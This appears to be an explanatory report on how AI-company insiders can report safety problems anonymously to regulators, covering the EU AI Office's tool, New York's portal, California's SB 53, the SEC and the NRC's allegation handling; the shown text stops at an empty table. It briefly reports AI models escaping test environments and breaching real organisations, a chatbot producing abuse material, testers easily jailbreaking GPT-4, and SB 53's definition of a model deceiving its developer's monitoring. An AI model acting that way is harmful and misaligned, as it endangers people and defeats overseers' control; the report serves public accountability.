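# Anonymous reporting to regulators about the safety of AI products

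## Who reports AI safety problems to regulators, and what anonymous means

An anonymous report to a regulator is a warning about wrongdoing or danger from someone the regulator cannot identify. Regulators of medicines, cars, aircraft and financial markets have accepted such reports for years, but the first official channel specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) opened only in November 2025, in the European Union. The people best placed to use it are insiders, meaning employees, contractors and others who learn of a problem through their work for or with a company. An insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it is a whistleblower, whether or not they give their name. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers across 15 industries and found that at least 90% had worked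 for the organisation they reported.

### What insiders know and regulators may not

AI companies test their own models before release, and outsiders see only the results that a company chooses or is required to disclose. In April 2025, people inside OpenAI told journalists that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. People using the released models could not have discovered this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders, gathered this case and 15 others from press coverage between March 2025 and February 2026. It did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts.

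Incidents can stay inside a company too. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one leading developer, which he did not name, had no working monitoring for about three to four weeks after a major release. In another case AIWI collected, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. xAI filed no reports with the US clearinghouse for such material in 2024, while other AI companies filed 67,000.

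Outsiders can sometimes see what an AI product does without knowing that the company decided to allow it. When Meta's chatbots held "romantic" conversations with children, outsiders could mistake the behaviour for a glitch. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) recounts how only a leaked internal document revealed that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved rules permitting it.

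Objections that managers overrule or ignore leave even fewer traces. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, helped test OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2022, before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse prohibited requests, but they easily got it to comply. Labenz got no answers from the staff running the tests, so he went to OpenAI's board. OpenAI then removed him from the programme, saying he had discussed the matter with outsiders. He did not consider going to a regulator, and would not have known which one to approach or whether anyone there would understand the problem.

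### Anonymous, confidential and public

A report is anonymous if the recipient does not know who sent it. It is confidential if the recipient knows the sender's name and promises not to reveal it. In a public report, an insider discloses the problem through the press, a website or a legislative hearing, with or without giving their name.

People often call confidential reports anonymous. All 16 of AIWI's "anonymous" cases reached the public through journalists, who usually know who their sources are. By the definitions here, many of those insiders probably reported confidentially to a journalist, who then published without the name. A regulator that knows an insider's name can telephone them, but someone might leak the file containing the name, or a court might demand it. A regulator that doesn't know the name can't reveal it, but also can't ask follow-up questions unless it runs a secure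 inbox. This is an encrypted web mailbox, opened with a code, through which the two sides can exchange messages.

Both named and anonymous reports can go through internal or external channels. Internal channels are within the company, such as a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or the board. External channels lead to a public authority. Insiders tend to report internally first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In those figures, about three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the matter at work. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with more than 80% of the last reports.

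It is hard to say how many insiders prefer to withhold their names. Beri and Baker found that only 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample reported anonymously, but they attribute the low figure to selection bias. They drew the sample from lists of famous cases, and a person whose name never came out is unlikely to become famous.

### Reports that do not come from insiders

Regulators also receive many other reports about the same products. Suppose that a self-driving car brakes too late and hits a cyclist. A passenger sends a consumer agency a customer complaint about the frightening ride. The cyclist or a doctor files a product injury report with the vehicle regulator, knowing what happened but little about why. The manufacturer files an incident report because the law requires it, as US rules have for certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. An engineer at the manufacturer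 then reports that the same failure had appeared in simulation a month earlier and that managers released the software anyway.

Only the engineer has made an insider's report, so the number of complaints or crash reports in a public database doesn't show how many insiders have come forward. An insider's report may be the only source for what the company knew beforehand, and it can also reveal that the company's own filing left something out.

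### Which authority would receive the report

No country has a single regulator for AI, so where to send a report depends largely on the product. The table gives the main authority for four kinds of product. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products.

| Product | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
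|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI device | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical-device authority of the member state | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
| Self-driving car | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicle-approval and market-surveillance authorities of the member state | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency |
| Consumer chatbot | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for unfair or deceptive practices. Gap: no federal authority for chatbot safety as such | National authorities; the EU AI Office if one company makes both the chatbot and its model | Ofcom, where the Online Safety Act applies. Gap: other harms |
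| General-purpose AI model | Gap: no federal authority with clear responsibility. In California, the state Attorney General | EU AI Office | Gap: no authority with clear responsibility |

The gaps are mostly in the bottom two rows. An insider at a medical-device maker has an obvious regulator to report to, but one who thinks a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon has a regulator in the EU and not in the UK. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but does not regulate their makers. The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, will take reports from people working outside the EU, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), and refers cases beyond its remit to member states' reporting channels.

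Some insiders have reported to an authority responsible for only part of the problem. Shane Jones of Microsoft took concerns about violent and sexualised pictures from the company's image generator to the FTC and the US Senate. According to AIWI, Microsoft kept the product on the market and updated some of its safety features. Insiders could also report to the SEC. It oversees what companies tell investors and doesn't regulate model safety, but Koch suggested that a company may have committed securities fraud if it advertised its safety policy to investors and then ignored it.

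### Why insiders stay silent or hide their names

Confidentiality agreements are the most direct obstacle to reporting. AI companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but a broadly worded agreement can leave an employee unsure whether a warning about safety counts as a breach. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism of the company even when it reveals no secrets.

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which AIWI gives as 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people would risk that much, but the others could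 still speak if nobody found out that they had.

The field is also small. Koch estimated that the core group of people who could spot the gravest problems numbers a few thousand worldwide. An engineer who falls out with one leading developer has only a handful of others to apply to. The harm can be less obvious than dismissal, and one respondent to an AIWI survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels. A small field also makes a sender easier to identify, since a detailed report may describe something that only five or six people knew. According to one press account that AIWI collected, OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and documents to work out who could have leaked a story.

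Insiders have reason to worry, judging by other industries. Of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, 57–67% suffered retaliation (dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm for reporting) and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. The ranges reflect cases with missing information. The retaliation rate among all whistleblowers could well be lower, because most of these people had given their names and the sample favours famous cases, which are more likely to have ended in open conflict.

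### The 2024 letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made these grievances public in a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies held substantial non-public information about the limits of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk, and had only weak duties to share any of it with governments. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it centres on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

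The 13 signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risk, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They did not define "verifiably", but presumably meant that senders should be able to check the protection themselves rather than trust the company. In return, they accepted that once such a process existed, staff should raise concerns through it first. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

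A formal complaint to the SEC followed within weeks. A letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024, written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The complaint concerned the freedom to report, not the safety of any product. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy and wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 1 August, asking whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had sought its permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI maintained that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. No SEC enforcement action over the agreements appears to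 have become public.

OpenAI dropped the rule that tied equity to silence, as The Information reported, and published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offered few specific protections and created a conflict of interest, because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. A revised version in January 2026 made the compliance team responsible for handling reports and linked to the California Attorney General's hotline. It met, in whole or in part, eight of 13 recommendations from AIWI, according to an article by The Information quoted in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances*. Transformer also reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy.

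In September 2025, California passed the first US state law protecting AI whistleblowers. By August 2026, several proposals were before Congress, but none had become law. Coventry University says the EU's channel meets most of the needs set out in the 2024 letter. That seems to overstate what the channel does, because it lets insiders report anonymously to one regulator, while most of the letter's requests were for promises from the companies.

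### The 2025 survey of insiders

AIWI surveyed people at the leading AI companies in 2025, and Koch described early results in The Cognitive Revolution. 55% of respondents did not know that their company's internal whistleblowing policy existed or where to find it, although the company claimed to have one. About half had low confidence in their own ability to judge risks. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand a report or act on it.

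These numbers are hard to interpret because Koch gave percentages without saying how many people responded, so "every respondent" could mean a dozen people or a hundred. Koch's team also talked to about 170 governance researchers and a number of insiders, but separately from the survey. AIWI shared the survey links through its own network, which probably drew in people already uneasy about their employers. It collected no names, which protected respondents but made it harder to confirm where they worked. The survey was still open when Koch spoke. It also predates the EU channel, so respondents were judging government authorities that mostly had no AI specialists to receive a report.

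The finding about judgement is the easiest to believe because it fits what insiders told AIWI in conversation. A senior safety employee at one company rated the difficulty of judging a risk's severity as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. For a later survey, AIWI worked with Coventry University and added trivial questions that only insiders could answer, to screen out impostors.

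### The stages of a report

A report passes through five stages once an insider decides to go to a regulator. In the first stage, sending, the insider chooses which authority to contact, what to attach and whether to give a name. Much of the risk of exposure arises at this stage, before any official reads the report.

Staff then sort the reports by whether the matter falls within their powers, how urgent it is and how far it can be checked. At the EU AI Office, three people receive all the reports, and the office has committed to confirming receipt within seven days.

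In the checking stage, investigators look for corroboration, which is evidence for the claim that does not depend on trusting the reporter. If an unnamed engineer writes that a test failed on a certain date, the regulator can demand the test log from the company without learning who the engineer is. A report counts as substantiated if the investigation finds it at least partly true.

The regulator may issue a warning, order the company to change or recall the product, or fine the company. It may also take no action if the conduct was dangerous but legal.

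Many reports never reach the last stage, publication. The law restricts what a regulator may release about an open investigation and about confidential business information, such as trade secrets. The company may also be able to identify the person who sent the report from a detail that seems harmless to the public. A regulator can therefore announce a recall or a fine without mentioning that an insider's report prompted the inquiry.

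## How insiders at AI companies can report without giving a name

An insider at an AI company can report anonymously through a few official routes. Which ones are open depends on the company, the insider's job and, most of all, whether the company has broken a law. Only the EU built its route specifically for AI. New York's Attorney General and the SEC take reports about AI through existing channels, and California requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel inside the company.

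### Who can use the EU tool, and for what

The European Commission's AI Office opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025. It is for people "professionally connected" to a company that provides a general-purpose AI model, or an AI system under the office's direct supervision. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, and AIWI adds suppliers. Someone who only uses the company's products doesn't qualify.

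The EU AI Office directly supervises a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Since amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, the office has also supervised AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, including Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. National authorities supervise most other systems, so an engineer at a company that makes diagnostic software would normally need to report to one of them.

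According to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the whistleblower tool accepts reports of possible breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The rules on general-purpose models matter most to insiders at the leading developers. Every provider of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the EU's whistleblower law, give the example of an employee who knows that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

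At the launch, the Commission welcomed information not only on breaches of the Act but also on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that the channel takes reports about how AI companies govern themselves as well as about their models. Insiders therefore don't have to work out which article of the Act applies. But the office enforces only the Act, so its staff may be unable to do anything about conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

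To qualify for legal protection, AIWI explains, insiders need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and pointed to a breach, but not definite proof, and the office will give feedback even if it finds no breach. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the law would protect someone who reported a risk arising only from that internal use. That uncertainty gives such an insider more reason to withhold their name.

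### From first message to feedback

The insider writes the report in any official EU language, attaches any supporting documents and can leave out their name. They can then follow the report's progress and answer questions through the secure inbox. If an engineer writes that the company skipped a test, the office can ask which version of the model was involved and when, and the engineer can reply a week later without giving an email address. The office also advises people who are unsure whether it is the right place to report.

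The three staff members who receive the reports need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI. Pingen adds that the office restricts internal access to the reports and uses certified encryption. An outside company appears to supply the software. PPC Land traced the front end of the office's separate complaints tool to EQS Group, and the whistleblower tool runs on the same web service.

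According to Pingen, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt and 14 working days to tell the insider whether it is competent to handle the case. It must explain within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done about the report. AIWI's account of the launch gives the first deadline as seven days, without "working", as does the EU rule for companies' internal channels. Pingen's version is more specific and safer to plan by, but the difference is small. For a report sent on Monday 1 February 2027, seven days would end on 8 February and seven working days on 10 February. The decision on competence would be due by 19 February and the feedback in early May, or early August at the latest.

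If a case belongs with a member state, the office refers it to the appropriate national channel. Koivula and Koch point out that some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports. An insider who used the secure inbox may therefore have to choose between giving a name and dropping the matter.

Much of the tool's protection depends on the AI Office keeping its promises. The office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the EU's Whistleblower Directive imposes on authorities in the member states. Its promise of confidentiality mattered most in the tool's first eight months, because the directive's protection from retaliation did not explicitly cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. AIWI thinks the safeguards look promising but says it cannot verify them in practice. It also advised the office on the tool's policies, so its praise is not wholly independent.

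No figures on the tool's use appear to be public, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether insiders trust it. Early figures might also be misleading, because some insiders may have waited to report until the AI Office could act. It began enforcing the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

### EU complaints that require a name

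The AI Office also runs an AI Act Complaints Tool, open to any person or organisation with grounds to think that an AI system breaks the Act. The European Commission warns users that the tool is not anonymous. An insider who chooses it by mistake could reveal their identity, because complainants must identify themselves, give contact details, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged breach in detail. According to PPC Land, the office asks for a name to check standing, the legal right to complain. The office treats complaints confidentially and asks for consent before it refers one to a national authority.

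The complaints tool is also narrower than the whistleblower tool, because it takes complaints about AI systems but not about breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. For those breaches, the Commission published another route on 31 July 2026, open only to companies that build products on another company's model. They sign a form and email it to the office, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* repeats the warning that the route is not anonymous. PPC Land found that the Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for 10 years after closing the file, and that the accused company can see the file to defend itself. A small firm might well hesitate to accuse the supplier its whole product depends on.

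Under these rules, people with no professional link to a developer can't use any of the three routes, even if they suspect that the developer skipped a required evaluation of its model. For such reports, the AI Office has to rely on the developer's business customers, who must give their names, and on insiders, who can report anonymously.

### New York's portal and its AI unit

On 17 September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it to her office. Her alert did not identify a company or an investigation. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on the news site FingerLakes1.com, says the alert applied to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and directed them to a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints.

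The New York Attorney General's whistleblower portal dates from 2019 and was never limited to AI, although Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* described it as a new website for AI whistleblowers. Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, a law firm's note, explained how it worked at its launch. The user had to download Tor, software that hides where a message comes from by relaying it through a series of other computers. After filing a complaint, the user received a unique code that let them return to it and exchange private messages with the office. New York therefore had something close to the AI Office's secure inbox six years earlier. Tor makes a sender harder to trace than an ordinary web form does, but an employee who installed it on a work laptop could attract their employer's attention.

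The alert's wording covers "unsafe" conduct, but the Attorney General needs a law to enforce. The laws the office named include New York's SHIELD Act, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect data, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids breaking into computers. The office can also bring civil cases over fraud and violations of privacy. None of these laws is specifically about AI safety, but they can apply to some serious incidents. Help Net Security describes how, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how three of Anthropic's Claude models breached real organisations during security evaluations. An insider's report of a similar break-in that the company had kept quiet would fit existing law, but a report that a model could help someone build a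 weapon might not.

New York's Attorney General will be able to act on more kinds of conduct from 1 January 2027, when the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect. The Act requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, even if the developer is based in California. Once the Act is in force, an insider will be able to report that a company hid an incident, and the Attorney General will be able to sue over it.

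On 17 November 2026 James announced a team to do that work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It belongs to the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals, and provide technical expertise for investigations elsewhere in the office. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says it appears to be the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI. In late November the office was still recruiting attorneys for it. Anyone who responded promptly to the September alert was therefore writing to an office without a dedicated AI team, which is a drawback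 if the report depends on the details of a model evaluation.

The alert may affect companies even if few people respond to it. A legal briefing on Mondaq told AI companies to expect current and former staff to take concerns to the Attorney General, whether or not those concerns were well founded. It advised companies to give employees a meaningful way to raise problems internally first and to train managers not to retaliate. AIWI expects the EU tool to have the same effect, because companies that want to hear about a problem before the regulator does will have to offer a channel people are willing to use.

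### California's anonymous channel inside the company

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires "large frontier developers" to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The legal research organisation LawAI found in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests. xAI met only the first. The list may have grown since, because it depends on how much computing power companies use to train their newest models.

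The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), calls for a "reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can anonymously disclose dangers or breaches of SB 53. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. The company must also tell these employees about their rights, through a permanently displayed notice or in writing once a year. That should help with the ignorance of company policies that AIWI's survey found.

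To send the monthly updates to someone who reports anonymously, a company needs a two-way system such as a secure inbox, not just a suggestion box. The quarterly reports make it harder for a manager to suppress a concern, because directors will see it without the employee having to approach them.

Such a channel may not be very anonymous. LawAI expects that companies can probably work out who sent a report, especially if they open the channel only to a small group. SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying, and it does not specify who should run the channel. In-house lawyers running it would have the same conflict of interest as under OpenAI's first policy, and an executive running it could be the subject of a report.

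Employees who distrust the internal channel can report directly to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 lets them use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the responsible government body. In November 2025, AIWI expected the Attorney General to introduce a channel in line with SB 53, but the law's section on employee reports mentions only the hotline.

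The only anonymous channel California guarantees is to the employer, the recipient with the strongest motive to identify the sender. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to offer anonymity or confidentiality, which LawAI counts among the law's main shortcomings. An older provision, section 1102.7 of California's Labor Code, requires the office to keep a caller's identity confidential, but only during the initial review of the call. Callers can decline to give a name, but they then have no assurance of hearing back, because only the company, not the state, has to provide monthly updates.

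### Covered employees and catastrophic risks

The employees who may use the internal channel, and who may report dangers that break no law, are what SB 53 calls "covered employees". The term means those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death, injury or loss of property
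- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

How many people this covers is unclear. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until one does, an engineer whom only the broad reading would cover can't be sure of being covered before sending a report.

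A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. To report one of these risks to the state, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that, because of the risk, the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. A good-faith belief is enough to report through the internal channel.

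Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. For example, a chatbot that encourages suicidal users to harm themselves could cause hundreds of deaths, but not in a single incident, and the harm doesn't fit any of the three categories. LawAI notes that cyberattacks directed by humans don't count either, whatever their scale. The threshold is far higher than in New York's general whistleblower law, which lets an employee report a significant danger to even one person. Meeting the threshold also requires an estimate that few people could make with confidence. An evaluation may show that a model gives better advice on growing pathogens than its predecessor did, but not whether 40 or 4,000 people would be hurt as a result.

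In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI's view is more favourable, partly because the people responsible for critical incidents are probably also best able to judge the risks, so a narrow group may send better-informed reports.

LawAI's stronger argument is that the narrow definitions apply only to reports about risk. California's general whistleblower statute lets any employee report a violation of the law to the government, and that includes violations of the new duties SB 53 places on companies. Large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services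 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. So a software engineer with no safety duties can report that the company ignored its own framework. An employee who doesn't know whether the company has reported an incident needs only reasonable cause to believe that it hasn't. LawAI thinks this will encourage companies to tell staff when they have filed a report, so that nobody goes to the Attorney General needlessly.

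This reply answers much of the criticism, but not all of it. Companies write their own frameworks, and an insider can't report a company for breaking a promise it never made. The general statute also protects only employees, while AI companies rely heavily on contractors to probe models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI says only that some long-term, full-time contractors might be able to argue in court that they should count as employees. Labenz, who tested GPT-4 from outside OpenAI, would probably not have qualified to use the channel.

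SB 53 lets some insiders report dangers that break no law, like those that worried the signatories of the 2024 letter, but it doesn't give any authority a clear duty to act on those reports. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. This gap seems a worse flaw than the vague definition of a covered employee, which a court could interpret broadly.

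### The SEC, when investors may have been misled

The SEC's programme is the only one of these that pays for information. Koivula and Koch credit it with more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. Anyone can send the SEC a tip without giving a name, but an anonymous reporter who wants an award must act through a lawyer. The lawyer verifies the client's identity, submits the report and passes on the agency's questions, much as a secure inbox would. Awards range from 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. Before the SEC pays, the reporter must reveal their identity to it, which makes the report confidential rather than anonymous.

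A safety problem falls within the SEC's remit only if the company may have misled its investors about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. Suppose tests show that a model gives substantial help with making a pathogen, and the company releases it anyway. If the company had told investors it would never release such a model, an insider could report a possible fraud. If it had told them nothing about the subject, the SEC might have no grounds to act, even though the model would be just as dangerous. The same rule applies to companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange, because the ban on securities fraud also protects people who buy shares in private companies.

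An American insider can report to both the SEC and the EU's AI Office. According to AIWI, reporting to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit protection under the SEC's programme, but the insider has to make a separate submission and should speak to a lawyer first. The AI Office offers expertise in AI but no rewards. People outside the United States can also use the SEC's programme, and in 2021 they received about 20% of its awards. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover AI more directly, including security failures that could let others acquire the technology, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

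### Help before reporting

Insiders who want a second opinion before they approach an authority can use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, to submit questions anonymously without disclosing confidential information. AIWI and the insider put together a panel of experts suited to the question, who help the insider work out, in an anonymous exchange, whether there may be cause for concern. The service is meant to help insiders who lack confidence in judging risks, a problem AIWI found in its own survey. However, a question with all confidential details removed may be too vague for an expert to answer.

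Psst, another support organisation, has a digital "Safe" where insiders can deposit encrypted information. They can ask for free legal advice straight away, or choose to be contacted only if other people raise similar concerns. Someone who has seen one suspicious test result can wait to learn whether colleagues have seen others, without asking them. A group is harder to dismiss than a lone employee, and a report that draws on several people's knowledge is harder to trace to any one of them.

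AIWI also puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free, and insiders can stay anonymous during the introduction. None of these organisations can require a company to hand over documents or change a product, so the insider or a lawyer still has to take the report to a regulator. A hotline reported in September 2026 takes reports from AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) rather than from people.

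### The official routes compared

The internal channel appears in the table because California law requires it, although it leads to the company and not to a regulator.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Can the sender stay unnamed? | What the sender hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the company, in any country | Breaches of the AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models; other dangers welcome | Yes, with a secure inbox | Receipt in 7 working days, decision on competence in 14, feedback in 3–6 months |
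| EU complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly; not the rules for general-purpose models | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit |
| EU channel for companies that build on another's model | Those companies only | Breaches of the rules for general-purpose models | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit |
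| New York Attorney General's portal | Anyone with relevant information | Violations of state law and some federal law; the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Messages through a unique code, as the portal worked in 2019 |
| California internal channel | Covered employees of large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Yes, but the company may be able to guess | Monthly updates |
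| California Attorney General | Covered employees for catastrophic risks; any employee for violations of law | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | SB 53 gives no guarantee | SB 53 requires no updates |
| SEC | Anyone, in any country | Safety problems about which the company may have misled investors | Yes, but only through a lawyer if they want an award, and not once the SEC pays | Questions and news through the lawyer, if there is one |

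## How a regulator checks a report from an unknown source

An official who opens an anonymous report can't look up the sender's job, motives or past reliability, and has only the report itself and whatever the regulator can find elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants and users of radioactive materials, calls such reports allegations. Its published handbook, *Management of Allegations* (2024), describes in unusual detail how it handles them, from the first telephone call to the closing of the file.

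### Powers and urgency

A regulator first checks whether a report falls within its powers. The NRC accepts any claim, however minor, that something is improper or inadequate in an activity it regulates. The problem need not be a potential violation, according to a presentation by an allegation coordinator at the agency (Hawkins, 2025). For example, staff will look into a claim that managers at a plant discourage workers from raising safety problems, although no regulation covers this and the NRC could not cite the plant for it. A similarly low threshold would suit AI, where many insiders worry about conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

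The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends complaints about electricity prices or X-ray machines to other authorities. It also passes on many concerns about radioactive materials to the 39 states that have agreed to regulate those materials. If the sender doesn't want the state to know their name, the NRC leaves the name out when it forwards the concern, but the sender must then contact the state to get an answer.

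Staff then consider how urgent the report is. The NRC's most serious category is an "overriding safety issue", an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. In such a case, staff brief senior managers and normally telephone the company, without waiting for a formal review. For an AI regulator, this category would include a report that someone is copying a model's weights, but not a report that a company skipped a test on a model due out next year.

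Urgent reports need to reach the right office quickly. Any NRC employee might receive one, so the agency trains all of them to recognise allegations, which they should forward to a coordinator within five calendar days. At the FDA, by contrast, a 2021 report about Abbott's infant formula plant took months to reach senior officials.

### Enough detail to check without the sender

The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* asks people to be specific and to report soon after the event, because documents become harder to retrieve and witnesses forget. A report that "the biology evaluation failed on 3 March, and the published results include only the second run" gives an investigator a date, a test and a document to check, which "safety testing here is a sham" does not.

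In 2024 the NRC received an anonymous claim that workers at the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois were afraid to raise concerns. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, the claim was not specific enough to evaluate. Later that year, inspectors examined the same subject in focus groups and interviews with 179 people, and judged the working environment adequate. They could not tell whether the sender had meant a particular team or manager.

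NRC staff try to get missing details from the sender. If a caller declines to leave contact details, staff record any number or name the phone displays, tell the caller they have it, and ask whether they may use it if they need more information, so someone who calls from a personal phone may be less anonymous than they intended. Callers who still refuse can ring back later and confirm they are the same person with an agreed code or a detail only they would know. Unlike a secure inbox, this arrangement doesn't let the NRC leave questions for the caller to find.

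Some claims are almost impossible to check without a name. To find out whether a company dismissed an engineer for reporting a danger, investigators have to ask the company about that engineer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally doesn't investigate retaliation if the person refuses to be identified, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*. It can still examine the danger the person reported.

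### The review board and its deadlines

A review board considers each allegation. It consists of a senior manager, the allegation coordinator and at least one other responsible member of staff. An investigator and a lawyer should join them if the case may involve deliberate or careless violations. The board judges how serious each concern would be for safety, then chooses whether to check it through an inspection, a technical review, a request to the company, an investigation, or a combination of these.

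| Step | Normal time limit | If the NRC doesn't know the sender |
|---|---|---|
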